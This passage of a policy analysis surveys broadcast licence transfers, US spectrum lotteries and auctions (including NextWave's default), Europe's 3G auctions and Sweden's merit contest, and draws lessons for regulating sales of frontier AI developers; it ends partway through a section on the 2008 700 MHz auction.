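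The second instruction limits the first by barring the FCC from comparing rival buyers. Without it, the instruction to treat a buyer like any other applicant might have suggested that such a comparison was needed, because the FCC had been obliged since *Ashbacker* to compare competing applicants for a new licence. The FCC can still refuse a buyer, as it refused Crosley, or approve one subject to duties, but it has to consider each buyer alone. Fisher pointed out that the change had no immediate effect on sales, because the FCC had already stopped comparing buyers. The change did prevent later commissioners from reviving the practice.

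### Channel 11 in St. Louis

The ban soon had a consequence Congress may not have foreseen. Five companies applied for television channel 11 in St. Louis, and the FCC held a comparative hearing. One applicant, the St. Louis Amusement Company, dropped out early because it expected the broadcaster CBS to win with its vast experience. CBS won in March 1957, and the other three applicants appealed.

Six months later CBS agreed to buy a station already broadcasting in the city on channel 4. It no longer needed channel 11, so it arranged to transfer its permit to 220 Television, one of the losing applicants. As a condition, 220 Television would pay $200,000 to each of the other two losing applicants who had appealed, and the appeals would end. The FCC gave public notice of both deals and, after nobody objected, approved them in October.

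St. Louis Amusement then objected, asking the FCC to reopen the hearing and choose again among the original applicants. The FCC replied that the company had no standing to complain, and the D.C. Circuit agreed in *St. Louis Amusement Company v. Federal Communications Commission* (1958). The FCC also argued that, even straight after a comparative hearing, the 1952 amendment allowed it to consider only whether 220 Television was qualified, not whether another losing applicant was better.

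The court dismissed the case on standing, so it didn't decide whether the FCC had read the law correctly. But it was clearly unhappy that, under the FCC's reading, a private company could decide who received a permit that the agency had just spent years awarding on merit. The judges suspected a serious gap in the law and suggested that Congress look at it. They saw no good reason for paying $400,000 to end two appeals, and thought the FCC should be able to ask how such payments affected the public.

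In a footnote, the court said that a company in CBS's position might well choose "not the strongest of the unsuccessful applicants but the weakest", because the new owner would become its competitor. CBS was staying in St. Louis on channel 4, and the new owner would operate channel 11. The court did not accuse CBS of choosing a weak applicant for this reason.

An AI company that sold one of its laboratories and stayed in the business would have the same motive to prefer a commercially weak buyer. Such a buyer would not necessarily be careless about safety, but it may have less money to spend on security and feel more pressure to release models early to catch up.

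### Should a regulator compare buyers?

The best reason to let the regulator compare buyers is that no one else in the sale has much incentive to do so on the public's behalf. A seller compares buyers by what they will pay and perhaps by how much trouble they will cause it afterwards. A regulator that sees only the seller's choice can reject a plainly unfit buyer, but it must approve a barely acceptable one even if an excellent buyer has offered the same price. Comparison also helps protect earlier choices made on merit, like the one CBS was able to undo within months.

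Fixing the price seems fair to the seller, but it helps a careful buyer only if that buyer can match the price. Suppose again that a careful buyer of an AI developer can pay up to $85 billion and a careless one up to $95 billion. If the seller has agreed to take $80 billion from the careless buyer, the careful one can match that, and a regulator can choose it. If the agreed price is $90 billion, the careful buyer can't match it, and the regulator has no other buyer to consider. Sellers prefer high prices, so a contest at the seller's price will often exclude the buyers it is meant to help. The regulator could let a safer buyer pay less, but then the seller would bear the cost of the public's preference and have even more reason to refuse to sell.

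Matching terms is also harder than matching a price. The offers for WHAS included ten years of studio rent, and KMED's owner avoided the FCC's choice of buyer by arguing about terms. A buyer of an AI company may pay in its own shares or promise computing capacity, which a rival cannot match exactly.

Letting officials choose among buyers would also be dangerous, because it would give them a prize to hand out. They would have to make the same judgements that worked so badly in the FCC's hearings, and applicants would again tailor their evidence to the criteria. Control of a frontier developer would be a larger prize than a broadcasting station, since the government could favour a buyer that would be politically useful. Private conversations like those the publisher and Autry had with the FCC's chairman are more worrying when several buyers are competing for the chairman's approval than when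 only one is under review. It would also be hard for a frontier developer to wait through proceedings as long as KMED's.

On the evidence from 1945 to 1949, the practical objections are stronger than the case for comparing buyers, at least for a procedure like Avco's that can't compel a sale. The WHAS case suggests a more modest alternative, in which a regulator with a firm standard refuses one buyer and waits for the seller to bring another. Over several rounds, this gives some of the benefit of a comparison and stays within the 1952 law. The quality of the final buyer then depends on the standard, because the seller has no reason to look for anyone better than the regulator will accept.

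## Spectrum auctions in the United States since 1994

In 1951, two years after the FCC gave up the Avco procedure, a student named Leo Herzel proposed in the *University of Chicago Law Review* that the agency auction its licences. The economist Ronald Coase made a longer case for auctions in 1959. He reasoned that spectrum is scarce, but so is land, and governments don't hold hearings to decide which farmer deserves a field. Once the law defines what a licence holder may transmit and where, price can determine who holds the licence, and the holder can later sell it to someone with a better use for it. Herzel had been reading Abba Lerner's work on how a socialist state could use prices, though Coase at first assumed he had got the idea from Chicago's free-market economists.

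Congress did not authorize spectrum auctions until 1993. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett 1998) lists more than two dozen failed proposals to charge for spectrum, beginning in 1927. In the 1970s the FCC started collecting fees on its own initiative, but the courts made it refund the money.

Hazlett argues that free licences gave officials influence over broadcasters. A broadcaster had good reason to please the agency that could take away its valuable free licence, so the FCC could influence programmes that the Constitution stopped it from regulating openly. This would explain why Congress gave up hearings first for mobile phones, which carry no programmes, and kept broadcasting out of the 1993 auction law. But broadcasters' dislike of paying for licences would also explain this.

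### Lotteries

In the early 1980s the FCC had two cellular telephone licences to award in each of 734 local markets, and hearings for all of them would have taken far too long. It asked Congress for the power to hold auctions or lotteries, and Congress allowed only lotteries. The theory was that any applicant who met minimum requirements would do, so the FCC could save time by picking one at random.

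The FCC held hearings for the 30 largest markets and lotteries for the other 1,408 licences between 1984 and 1989. Each entrant was supposed to show that it had the money and skill to build a telephone system. Firms known as application mills sold the required engineering plans and financial papers, and the FCC received nearly 400,000 applications. Hazlett estimates that between $500 million and $1 billion was wasted on the applications.

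Bazelon, Beider and Moore reported in *Where Do We Go From Here?*, a 1997 study for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), that some winners made tens of millions of dollars by reselling their licences. Critics cited in *Telecommunications*, a 2005 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), said that several years could pass before a licence reached a company able to use it.

Screening buyers of AI companies by their written applications could create a similar trade, since a safety plan is probably at least as easy to commission as a radio engineering study.

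### How the auctions work

The 1993 law let the FCC auction licences for services that customers subscribe to, such as mobile phones and paging. It required the agency to make sure small businesses won some of them, and barred it from considering revenue when deciding what each band of frequencies was for.

The FCC had thousands of licences to sell, and many were worth more together than apart. A company building a national phone network would pay more for the Chicago licence if it was also going to get Detroit's. If the FCC sold licences one after another, bidders would hold back on the early ones for fear of losing the later ones. The economists Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee were the main designers of an alternative, the simultaneous multiple-round auction.

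1. The FCC announces the licences and who may bid. In the early phone auctions it kept cellular companies from buying large blocks in areas they already served, and reserved two of the six blocks for small businesses.
2. Each applicant makes an upfront payment based on the population covered by the licences it may want. The payment sets the bidder's eligibility, which is the most population it can bid for at any one time.
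3. Bidding takes place in rounds, with every licence open at once. After each round the FCC publishes the highest bid for each licence, and a new bid has to beat it by a set minimum, such as 5%.
4. An activity rule makes bidders take part from the start. In every round, a bidder must lead or make new bids on licences that cover a set share of its eligibility, or lose some of that eligibility for good. Suppose a bidder has paid for 60 million people and the rule requires two-thirds. It must be active on licences covering 40 million. If it is active on only 30 million, its eligibility falls to 45 million. Without this rule, everyone would wait to see what the others bid.
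5. The auction closes when a round passes with no new bid on any licence. Until then a bidder who loses Chicago can still switch to another city.

The first auction, for national paging licences in July 1994, took 47 rounds over five days. The five largest licences were close substitutes, and each sold for $80 million.

A known weakness of the design was that a bidder could still win the Chicago licence at a price that made sense only if it also won Detroit. Some critics, including an official at the Commerce Department, wanted bidders to be able to make all-or-nothing offers for a group of licences, but the FCC thought this was too likely to fail. Someone selling a single AI company wouldn't have this problem, but might if they sold the computing clusters and the research staff separately.

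### The winner's curse

Repeated rounds also help bidders to judge what a licence is worth. In 1994 bidders had to guess how many people would buy mobile phones. Suppose a licence will turn out to be worth $100 million to whoever holds it, and five bidders estimate its value at $80, $90, $100, $110 and $120 million. The estimates are right on average, but if each bidder makes a single sealed bid equal to its own estimate, the most optimistic one wins and overpays by $20 million. Economists call this the winner's curse. When bidders are uncertain about a value that is much the same for all of them, the winner is likely to have overestimated it.

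Experienced bidders guard against the winner's curse by bidding less than their estimate. How much less depends on guesses about their rivals, so a sealed bid is a poor guide to the bidder's estimate. In an open auction, the bidder who estimated $120 million can see others drop out at $80 and $90 million and revise its own figure. If well-informed rivals are still bidding at $110 million, it can continue with more confidence. However, Bazelon and colleagues note that a seller worried about collusion may prefer sealed bids, and collusion is easier when there are few bidders.

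Open bidding helps only if some bidders know something the others don't, and it does little when they are all too optimistic. Buyers of a frontier AI developer would have to estimate its future sales and the cost of accidents, lawsuits and safety work. The winner would tend to be a bidder who underestimated those costs, and its rivals might not have better information.

### What the auctions achieved

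Auctions were faster than hearings. GAO found that the FCC took an average of less than a year from the first application to grant a licence by auction, and more than 18 months by comparative hearing. The cellular hearings for 30 markets had taken over two years, while the FCC auctioned and assigned phone licences covering the whole country within several months.

The auctions also attracted far fewer speculators than the lotteries. One group of 30 cellular licences had drawn more than 5,000 lottery applications, while only 30 companies applied for the first 99 broadband phone licences sold at auction. The FCC spent $49 million on auctions up to 1996, perhaps half of it on design and equipment that it could reuse. Nobody has a reliable figure for what the hearings and lotteries cost the agency.

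Revenue was much higher than Congress's budget experts had forecast but varied widely between auctions. The table uses figures from Bazelon and colleagues and from Hazlett. A megahertz is a unit of bandwidth, and the lettered blocks are all for mobile phones.

| Auction | Licences | Rounds | Bidders per licence at the start | Winning bids | Price per person per megahertz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
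| National paging, 1994 | 10 | 47 | 8.8 | $617 million | $3.12 |
| Regional paging, 1994 | 30 | 105 | 6.1 | $395 million | $3.46 |
| A and B blocks, 1994–95 | 99 | 112 | 1.9 | $7.0 billion | $0.51 |
| C block, 1995–96 | 493 | 184 | 6.7 | $10.2 billion, including a resale of 18 licences | $1.35 |
| D, E and F blocks, 1996–97 | 1,479 | 276 | 1.7 | $2.5 billion | $0.33 |

C block winners could pay in instalments at a low interest rate. Adjusting for this lowers their price to about $0.80, still well above the others. Among the phone auctions, prices were highest where each licence had the most bidders. The A and B blocks had few bidders, partly because the FCC had kept cellular companies out of their own areas and let potential rivals form joint ventures before the bidding. The price was $1.05 in Chicago, where three large groups competed for the licences, but only $0.56 in New York.

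The price in an auction with few bidders may be a poor measure of what the asset is worth, and an auction of a frontier AI developer would probably have few bidders.

It is harder to tell whether the licences went to the companies that valued them most, since bidders rarely disclose the most they would pay. Bazelon and colleagues looked for indirect evidence. Similar licences mostly sold for similar prices, and three large groups assembled nearly national networks. By early 1997 the owners of A and B licences had resold only three of them, which suggests that few had found another company that valued a licence more than they did.

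Critics feared that phone companies would recover what they paid at auction by charging customers more. GAO concluded that auctions had little or no effect on consumer prices, citing a statistical study of cellular prices from 1985 to 1998 that found no effect. Kwerel and Strack add that within a given market, operators that got their licences free in hearings or lotteries charged no less than those that had paid. On a panel of experts that GAO consulted, ten thought auctions had no effect on prices, five thought auctions raised them and three thought auctions lowered them.

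GAO reached the same conclusion about investment, but with less support. Eight panellists thought auctions increased investment, seven thought they reduced it and five saw no effect. The panel also included well-known advocates of auctions, such as Hazlett. But of the 17 panellists who answered a question about the most efficient way to assign licences, 11 chose auctions and none chose hearings or lotteries. All this evidence concerns the price and supply of phone service, so it can't show how auction winners would behave on matters that customers don't notice or pay for, which include much AI safety work.

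### Checking the winner afterwards

The FCC still screens applicants when it auctions licences. Before bidding, an applicant discloses its owners and certifies that it is qualified to hold a licence. The FCC does most of its checking after the auction, when the winner files a full application. Other companies can object, and the agency must be satisfied with the winner's legal standing, finances and character before it issues the licence. Legal challenges followed most of the early auctions. By the end of 1996 the Treasury had recorded only $8 billion of more than $20 billion in winning bids, because much of this post-auction work was unfinished.

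Checking only winners saves the FCC from reviewing companies that would have lost. But by the time it checks a winner, it already has a high bid, and refusing the bidder means holding another auction that may raise less money. NextWave, a company formed in 1995 to bid for C-block licences, shows how this can weaken a review.

The C block was for small businesses, and NextWave's investors included Qualcomm, Sony and a large South Korean electronics company. Rivals complained that such bidders were fronts. The FCC's rules allowed large companies to hold up to 85% of a "small" bidder's equity, provided that qualifying investors controlled the votes. Like the applicant groups in the broadcast hearings, bidders organised themselves to fit the test. After NextWave won, the FCC found that it had too much foreign ownership. In early 1997 the agency granted the licences anyway and gave the company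 six months to restructure. It said it wouldn't necessarily cancel the licences if NextWave failed to do so.

### NextWave

NextWave had bid about $4.74 billion for 63 licences, almost half the total bid for the C block. To help small businesses, the FCC required winners to pay only 10% of the price by the time it issued the licences. They could pay the rest over ten years at the US government's own borrowing rate, with only interest due for the first six. Analysts thought these terms were equivalent to a discount of 20% to 40%.

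Several C-block winners soon found that investors wouldn't finance them at the prices they had bid, and they asked the FCC for easier terms. The FCC temporarily suspended payments and let companies return licences in exchange for having debt cancelled. But it refused to let anyone keep a licence for less than the full bid, which would have been unfair to bidders who had stopped at a price they could afford. On 8 June 1998, the deadline for choosing an option, NextWave filed for bankruptcy.

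The company argued that the licences had been worth less than $1 billion by the time it received them. A bankruptcy court agreed and let it keep them for $1.02 billion. A federal appeals court in New York reversed this decision. The government's lawyers, Clement, Wallace and colleagues, later repeated the appeals court's reasoning to the Supreme Court in *FCC v. NextWave and Artic Slope v. NextWave*. On this reasoning, the FCC had used the bids as a "predictive mechanism" to identify who would make best use of the licences, not simply to sell property, and a company that couldn't pay its bid had turned out to be the wrong choice.

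NextWave then offered to pay everything it owed, about $4.3 billion. The FCC replied that the licences had been cancelled automatically when the company missed a payment deadline in October 1998. The FCC auctioned them again, and in early 2001 bidders offered $15.85 billion. Within five years, the same licences had been valued at $4.74 billion, about $1 billion and $15.85 billion. An auction can show only what bidders will pay on a particular day, and AI companies' prospects change at least as quickly as mobile phone companies' did.

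In June 2001 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the FCC could not cancel the licences, and in January 2003 the Supreme Court agreed by eight votes to one. Section 525 of the Bankruptcy Code forbids a government body to revoke a bankrupt company's licence solely because the company hasn't paid a debt that bankruptcy could wipe out. The FCC argued that it had acted as a regulator protecting its auctions, and that prompt payment was a condition of the licence. Writing for the majority in *FCC v. NextWave Personal Communications Inc*, Justice Antonin Scalia (2003) answered that the agency's motive was irrelevant and that "a debt is a debt", even if it is also a condition. He pointed out that no law had required the FCC to sell on credit and that it could have left bidders to borrow from private lenders.

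The ruling cost the government the billions it could have received from the second auction, as UPI (2003) reported. It probably also explains why GAO's 2005 count of auction revenue, $14.5 billion, was less than half of Kwerel and Strack's earlier total from 27 auctions. Their total presumably included winning bids that bidders never paid.

Meanwhile, the public had got no service from the licences, which were still unused in October 2002, more than six years after the auction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High Court Hears Arguments in NextWave Licensing Case*. After the ruling, NextWave sold some of the licences to Cingular, returned others to the FCC and then sold itself to Verizon Wireless. Established phone companies therefore ended up with much of the spectrum that the FCC had set aside for small businesses.

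The judgment is narrow. Section 525 protects a company that hasn't paid its debts, but it would not stop a regulator from revoking a licence because the holder had broken a safety rule, even if the holder was bankrupt at the time. A regulator that wants to keep control over the owner of an AI developer should therefore collect the money at the start and base any continuing licence conditions on conduct.

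### Why buyers who can walk away bid most

NextWave may have believed in its business plan, but the credit terms would have encouraged anyone to bid too much. Suppose a licence is equally likely to turn out to be worth $8 billion or $1 billion. On average it is worth $4.5 billion, and a bidder that must pay in full either way can't sensibly offer more than that.

Another bidder has the same expectations but pays 10% down and can abandon the licence. If it bids $7.2 billion, it makes $800 million in the good case. In the bad case it abandons the licence and loses its $720 million deposit. That bet is worthwhile, so it will outbid the first company by a wide margin without having a better plan for the licence. With a 50% deposit, its highest worthwhile bid would fall to about $5.3 billion.

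In this example the seller doesn't lose on average if it can take the licence back at once, because it collects a very high price half the time and otherwise keeps the deposit and a licence worth $1 billion. The harm comes from delay and from choosing the bidder with the least to lose. One early C-block default did the FCC little harm. BDPCS had bid $874 million for 17 licences and failed to pay just after the auction, before it had received them, and the FCC resold them within about two months for roughly the same amount. NextWave, by contrast, already held its licences when it stopped paying, and a bankruptcy court protected it.

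In April 1997, more than a year before NextWave's bankruptcy, Bazelon and colleagues reported that critics thought the credit terms let uninformed bidders gamble on rising prices with little to lose. The second-largest C-block winner, which owed the government about $1.3 billion, had just gone bankrupt. Bazelon and colleagues reasonably blamed the credit rather than auctions as such. The A- and B-block winners had to pay their bids soon after the auction, and there was no similar wave of defaults. The FCC made its credit terms less generous for the F block and later stopped offering instalments.

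A bid is useful evidence about a buyer only if the buyer will have to pay it and cover the other costs of ownership, such as the damage from a serious AI accident. A buyer might escape these costs through bankruptcy, a problem that auction theorists study as limited liability. Requiring the full price in cash before the transfer would prevent another default like NextWave's, but it wouldn't make the owner pay for later harm.

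### The lapse in 2023 and the auctions of 2026

The FCC's power to hold auctions has always been temporary, and in March 2023 Congress let it expire for the first time. The agency then believed it couldn't issue licences it had already sold. T-Mobile, which had paid for licences it won in 2022, had to wait until Congress passed a special law in December 2023. In July 2025, Congress passed a budget law that restored the general power until 2034 and told the FCC to auction a large amount of new spectrum.

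The FCC opened its first auction in four years on 2 June 2026, offering 200 mobile licences that had been inactive for more than ten years, according to Telecompaper's *FCC starts auction of 200 5G-grade spectrum licences*. Most of them had a history somewhat like NextWave's. Two companies backed by the satellite broadcaster DISH had won them in an auction that ended in 2015, and had claimed discounts meant for small businesses. The FCC refused the discounts, and the companies paid for some of their licences and gave up the ones in the 2026 auction.

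Seventeen companies qualified to bid in the 2026 auction, which raised $3.5 billion in 22 rounds, as Telecompaper's *US raises USD 3.5 billion in auction of 5G spectrum* reports. Congress had authorised this auction separately in December 2024 to pay for replacing Chinese equipment in American phone networks. Up to $3.3 billion of the proceeds will repay a Treasury loan for that programme, according to Stan's *A US spectrum auction just raised $3.5B to pay for ripping out Huawei* (2026). In November 2026 the FCC was preparing to auction exclusive licences in the upper C-band, a sale the wireless industry had wanted for much longer, according to Law360's *FCC To Kick Off Upper C-Band Auction In Wireless Biz Boost*.

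## Third-generation mobile licences in Europe: auctions and merit contests side by side

In 2000 and 2001, governments across western Europe licensed companies to run third-generation (3G) mobile networks, which would bring fast internet access to phones. Nine countries held auctions, while others, including Sweden, Spain and France, held merit contests. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the two methods, because the governments offered similar frequencies for the same technology, often to the same companies.

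### The British auction

Britain began planning its auction in 1997. The government's main aims were to put the licences to good use and to promote competition, with revenue secondary. Binmore and Klemperer, who advised the government, explain in *The Biggest Auction Ever* (2001) that they worried most about attracting new companies. Britain's four existing operators had masts, customers and familiar brands, so if the government sold four licences by rising bids, outsiders would expect to lose and wouldn't spend money preparing to bid.

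The advisers therefore designed a hybrid called an Anglo-Dutch auction. The price would rise until five bidders remained, and those five would make sealed bids for the four licences. An outsider might then win if an established operator bid too low in the sealed round. But engineers later concluded that there was room for five licences, and the government switched to a multiple-round auction like the FCC's. No bidder could win more than one licence, so at least one had to go to a newcomer, and the government reserved one of the two largest for a newcomer. Every licence holder had to build a network covering 80% of the population by 2007.

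Thirteen companies bid. The auction closed on 27 April 2000, after 150 rounds over seven weeks, and raised about £22.5 billion, far more than the £2 billion to £5 billion the press had predicted. Vodafone paid about £6 billion for the other large licence, and the other existing operators paid about £4 billion each. TIW, a newcomer, won the reserved licence for about £4.4 billion. The high total was partly luck. *The Auction of Radio Spectrum for the Third Generation of Mobile Telephones* (2001), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, notes that telecom shares were at an all-time peak and that bidders especially wanted to win the first big European market.

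All five winners paid in full within days, so Britain had no equivalent of NextWave. But Binmore and Klemperer thought the deposits, capped at £100 million, were too small to hold a bidder to an offer of several billion.

The auction had less influence over who controlled the winners. By July 2000 the Hong Kong conglomerate Hutchison Whampoa and two partners had bought out TIW in a deal that valued its licence at £6 billion. Some bidders told the National Audit Office that they hadn't known during the auction that Hutchison was involved. Another winner, Orange, passed from Vodafone to France Telecom. The licences were not transferable, but a company kept its licence when its shares changed hands. A rule against transferring an AI developer's licence would have the same gap unless it also covered sales of the developer.

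### Similar rules in the Netherlands

In July 2000 the Netherlands copied the British auction, but it had five existing operators for its five licences, so newcomers were not guaranteed one. According to Klemperer's *How (Not) to Run Auctions* (2001), the strongest outsiders, including Hutchison and Deutsche Telekom, became partners of the existing operators. Only Versatel, a weak newcomer, bid against them. Telfort, one of the existing operators, then wrote to Versatel, threatening to sue for damages if it went on bidding. Telfort claimed that Versatel knew it couldn't win and must be trying to raise its rivals' costs or get access to their networks. Versatel complained to the government, but the government took no action and Versatel stopped bidding. Excluding Telfort would have ended the auction immediately, because only five bidders would have remained for the five licences.

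The Dutch auction raised less than €3 billion, although the government had forecast almost €10 billion. Klemperer calculates that this was about €170 per person, compared with more than €600 in both Britain and Germany. The Dutch auction took place between the British and German ones, so a cooling market can't explain most of the difference.

Klemperer had warned of this result and thinks the Anglo-Dutch design would have raised much more. He invented that design, but Denmark's experience gives him some support. In September 2001 Denmark also offered as many licences as it had operators, but it used sealed bids. A newcomer won a licence, and the auction raised €95 per person, almost double most forecasts, even after telecom shares had collapsed.

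The Netherlands' 3G auction failed mainly at price discovery. The same five operators would probably have won under better rules, so the licences may well have gone to the right companies. But the few likely bidders for a frontier AI developer might also join forces before an auction.

### Did high prices starve investment?

Critics of the British auction complained almost immediately that companies which had spent billions on licences would have too little left to build networks, or would charge customers more. Bidders told the National Audit Office that the auction had made it significantly harder to raise money. The debts of Europe's big mobile groups roughly doubled or tripled during 2000.

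Licences account for only part of that debt. British Telecom owed £27.9 billion by March 2001. It had spent £9.4 billion of this on licences in three countries and most of the rest on stakes in other companies. The other four British winners had already arranged finance for their networks. The National Audit Office found "no strong evidence" that the price would do wider economic harm, but it reported in October 2001, before the winners had launched their services.

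Binmore and Klemperer reply to the critics by imagining that the government refunds every licence fee, with interest, in 2010. The operators would already be charging the most profitable prices, so they would have no reason to cut them, and their shareholders would keep the refund. By the same logic, a mast that will earn more than it costs is worth building whatever the company paid for its licence. Vodafone and Hutchison said that the high price gave them more reason to launch quickly, which contradicts both this theory and the critics.

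The argument applies only to lump sums. The US government once auctioned oil tracts to the companies that offered it the largest share of their revenue. A winner that owed 80% would develop a field only if the oil was worth more than five times the cost of producing it, and most fields stayed undeveloped. If the buyer of an AI developer promised the seller a share of future revenue, it would face a similar problem with each new investment.

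Binmore and Klemperer also concede that a company that has spent its cash may have to pay more to borrow and might then give up a worthwhile project, though they doubt that this happens often with very profitable ones. They were defending their own auction, but the other side has an interest too. GSMA's *Effective Spectrum Pricing in Europe* (2017), a study for the mobile operators' trade body, linked high spending on spectrum with lower quality and take-up of mobile broadband. *The Impact of Spectrum Prices on Consumers* makes a second argument, that companies must recover their licence fees in the long run or they will earn no return. That is true, but bidders forecast their profits before deciding what to pay, so a fee based on a sound forecast already leaves room for a return.

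The GSMA, a trade body, acknowledged in *The impact of spectrum prices* (2019) that earlier research had left it unclear whether high prices caused the poor results. Both could have the same cause. Hazlett and Muñoz (2009) point out in *A welfare analysis of spectrum allocation policies* that rules favouring monopoly make licences more valuable while harming the public. Cambini and Garelli (2017), in *Spectrum fees and market performance*, found no significant correlation between fees and operators' revenues in 24 countries from 2005 to 2014. This is some evidence that customers don't end up paying the fees, but it reveals little about investment. The sunk-cost argument is probably right for companies that can borrow easily, but nobody has settled how much high fees harm the others.

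### Sweden's contest of promises

Sweden's regulator, the National Post and Telecom Agency (PTS), held a merit contest partly because it believed the law ruled out both auctions and lotteries. It thought it had to choose on grounds connected with the aims of telecommunications law. It offered four licences and charged each applicant only 100,000 kronor, about $10,000. Ten groups applied by the deadline of 1 September 2000.

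In *3G Mobile Policy*, Hultén, Andersson and Valiente describe a two-stage contest run by PTS, the Swedish telecoms regulator. PTS first screened applicants on their finances, technical plans, business plans and expertise. It then scored those that passed on how much of Sweden they promised to cover by the end of 2003, 2006 and 2009. Applicants earned one point for every 10,000 people covered and one for every 30 square kilometres, but points for area could not exceed 20% of the points for population. They could calculate their scores in advance.

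| Applicant | Base stations by end of 2003 | Estimated cost (billion kronor) | Population promised by end of 2003 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europolitan | 20,000 | 27.5 | 100% | Won |
| HI3G (Hutchison and a Swedish investor) | 20,184 | 36.9 | 100% | Won |
| Orange | 8,635 | 19.7 | 100% | Won |
| Tele2 | 10,186 | 17.7 | 100% | Won |
| Telenordia | 7,200 | 14.0 | 98% | Lost on points |
| Telia | 4,100 | 6.8 | 100% | Failed screening: weak signal, low speeds |
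| Reach Out Mobile | 5,238 | 15.8 | 100% | Failed screening: project organisation, low rural speeds |
| Mobility4Sweden | 8,760 | 15.3 | 100% | Failed screening: long-term finance |
| Tenora | 7,550 | 11.2 | 100% | Failed screening: finance, reliability, equipment |
| Broadwave | 4,700 | 14.7 | 81% | Failed screening: coverage, finance, expertise |

The points for area made no difference. Under the formula, an applicant that covered the whole population reached the limit with about 5,300 square kilometres, little more than 1% of Sweden, and every finalist promised over 110,000. Four of the five finalists promised to reach practically everyone by the end of 2003 and got the maximum score of 3,977. Telenordia, the fifth, scored 3,940 and lost. If it had also promised to reach the last 2% of the population, all five would have tied, and PTS could not have used the scores to choose between them.

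Telia's defeat was a shock. The former state monopoly had about half the country's mobile subscriptions, and Tech Monitor had reported that all three existing operators were almost certain to win licences. PTS decided that Telia needed three times as many rural base stations as it proposed, and that connections over more than half of its network would be too slow for the videoconferencing in its own business plan.

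PTS was less troubled by plans that looked too ambitious. Europolitan and HI3G each intended to build about 700 base stations a month. HI3G had no existing network in Sweden and planned to spend more than five times as much as Telia. So the screening excluded applicants who promised too little, but it didn't effectively test whether the others could carry out their plans.

Three losing applicants went to court. In June 2001 the court upheld the decision, although it thought PTS's comparison of coverage maps seemed "unscientific". The whole process had taken 13 months, far less than a typical American comparative hearing.

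### What the winners built

The winners soon began to share networks. In January 2001 Telia agreed to build one jointly with Tele2, using Tele2's licence. Europolitan and HI3G also partnered, and Orange joined them in May. The rules allowed this as long as each licence holder covered 30% of the population with its own equipment. As a result, much of the country had two networks instead of the four promised.

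The licences required working networks by January 2002. According to Ericsson's *Historic highs*, all four winners met the deadline, but their networks reached only a few blocks from their head offices and only selected staff could use them.

By August 2002 the telecom boom was over, and Orange asked for a later deadline and a lower coverage target. The other winners also asked for more time, and PTS refused them all. In December PTS learned from a press release that Orange was leaving Sweden. Orange spent two years trying to pass its licence to another company, then gave it up. In 2001 the Finnish company Sonera had already handed back the Norwegian licence it had won in a merit contest.

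Larsson (2008), in *Non-Legal Aspects of Legally Controlled Decision-Making*, describes what happened to the remaining promises. The networks were due to reach 8.86 million people, or 99.98% of the population, by the end of 2003, but they reached only 65% to 75% of that target. PTS could have fined the operators but gave them until December 2004 instead. It then lowered the signal strength that counted as coverage in thinly populated areas, which cut the cost of the unfinished part by up to a quarter, and gave them more time because the conditions had changed. In 2006 it lowered the required signal strength again, which raised measured coverage from about 94% to 98% without any new base stations. Telia had failed the technical screening, but the network it built with Tele2 was the first to meet the licence conditions, in December 2006. The other two operators followed in June 2007.

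The operators blamed local councils for being slow to approve masts, but Larsson found that this couldn't explain the gaps in some areas. He also found that Europolitan had asked PTS, before the contest, to set clear penalties for missing the targets so that applicants wouldn't promise too much. The licence conditions contained no specific penalties, and Europolitan made the largest promise possible. If it had promised only 98%, it would have tied with Telenordia for the fourth licence. A regulator that scored buyers of an AI developer on their safety commitments would create the same pressure to overpromise, unless it set the penalties before anyone applied and was willing to impose them.

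American broadcasters' promises in comparative hearings had mostly gone unchecked. PTS had measurable promises to check, received regular reports and could fine operators, but it still didn't enforce the deadline. Larsson suggests that leniency may have been sensible, since a bankrupt operator would have helped nobody, but it was unfair to applicants who had made more realistic promises.

Yet by mid-2007 three operators reached almost the whole population of Sweden, a sparsely populated country, while British licences required only 80% coverage by that year. Sweden might have achieved as much by auctioning licences with a high coverage requirement. PTS had let applicants propose their own coverage levels because it feared that a demanding minimum would deter them, as had happened with some earlier licences.

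### Why the comparison can't settle the matter

A handful of countries is too few to separate the effect of the award method from that of other differences between them, such as population density, the number of existing operators and the rules on sharing masts. Timing matters just as much. European telecom shares fell by more than a third between the British auction and the Swiss one in late 2000, then lost almost half their remaining value before the Danish one. Sweden's winners had promised to build nearly all of their networks by the end of 2003, so most of the work fell during the slump. The slump may have contributed more to their delays than the merit contest did.

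The countries' results also weren't independent, because Vodafone, Hutchison and Orange held licences in both Britain and Sweden. Binmore and Klemperer point out that a company which pays a large fee in one country has no reason to cut investment there rather than elsewhere. Telefónica's consortium paid over $7 billion for a German licence, while Telefónica paid almost nothing for its Spanish one, but that didn't make Germany a worse place to build a network. If the British and German auctions did leave companies short of money, those companies might have cut investment in Sweden, and Orange might even have left Sweden for that reason. Anyone comparing Britain and Sweden would then wrongly blame the merit contest for damage the auctions had caused.

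Sweden later changed its method and in 2008 auctioned another band of frequencies for 2.1 billion kronor, according to PTS's *Licences in 2500-2690 MHz* (2008). Under a later licence, Telia must spend 300 million kronor of its licence fee on extending coverage in areas that PTS specifies, according to the law firm CMS's *5G regulation and law in Sweden*.

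## Public-interest conditions: the 700 MHz auction and the DISH commitments

Sweden let applicants propose their own coverage targets and rewarded the largest promises. A regulator can instead set the duty and attach it to the asset, so every bidder knows what the winner must do. The FCC did this in 2008, when it auctioned frequencies around 700 megahertz that television stations were giving up as they moved to digital broadcasting. Phone companies wanted these frequencies badly because their signals travel far and pass through walls well. The auction raised more than $19 billion.

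The FCC divided the spectrum into five blocks and attached special conditions to two of them. The C block sold, and its winner had to let customers use any phone and any software on its network. The winner of the D block would have had to build a network and share it with police and fire services, but that block didn't sell.

### Google and the reserve price

American phone companies at the time largely decided which phones and applications their customers could use. According to *The "Google Effect" in the FCC's 700 MHz Auction* (Brusco, Lopomo and Marx, 2008), Google and the internet-calling company Skype lobbied the FCC for an open-access rule, which Verizon and AT&T opposed. The FCC applied the rule only to the C block. It also barred the winner from "locking" phones, or setting them so they won't work with another company's service.

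The FCC didn't know how much the open-access rule would reduce bids, so it set a reserve price of $4.64 billion for the block. The rule would stand if bids reached the reserve; otherwise, the FCC would offer the block again at the same reserve without the rule. This limited what the government could lose by imposing the rule, but it also gave phone companies a reason to hold back their bids.

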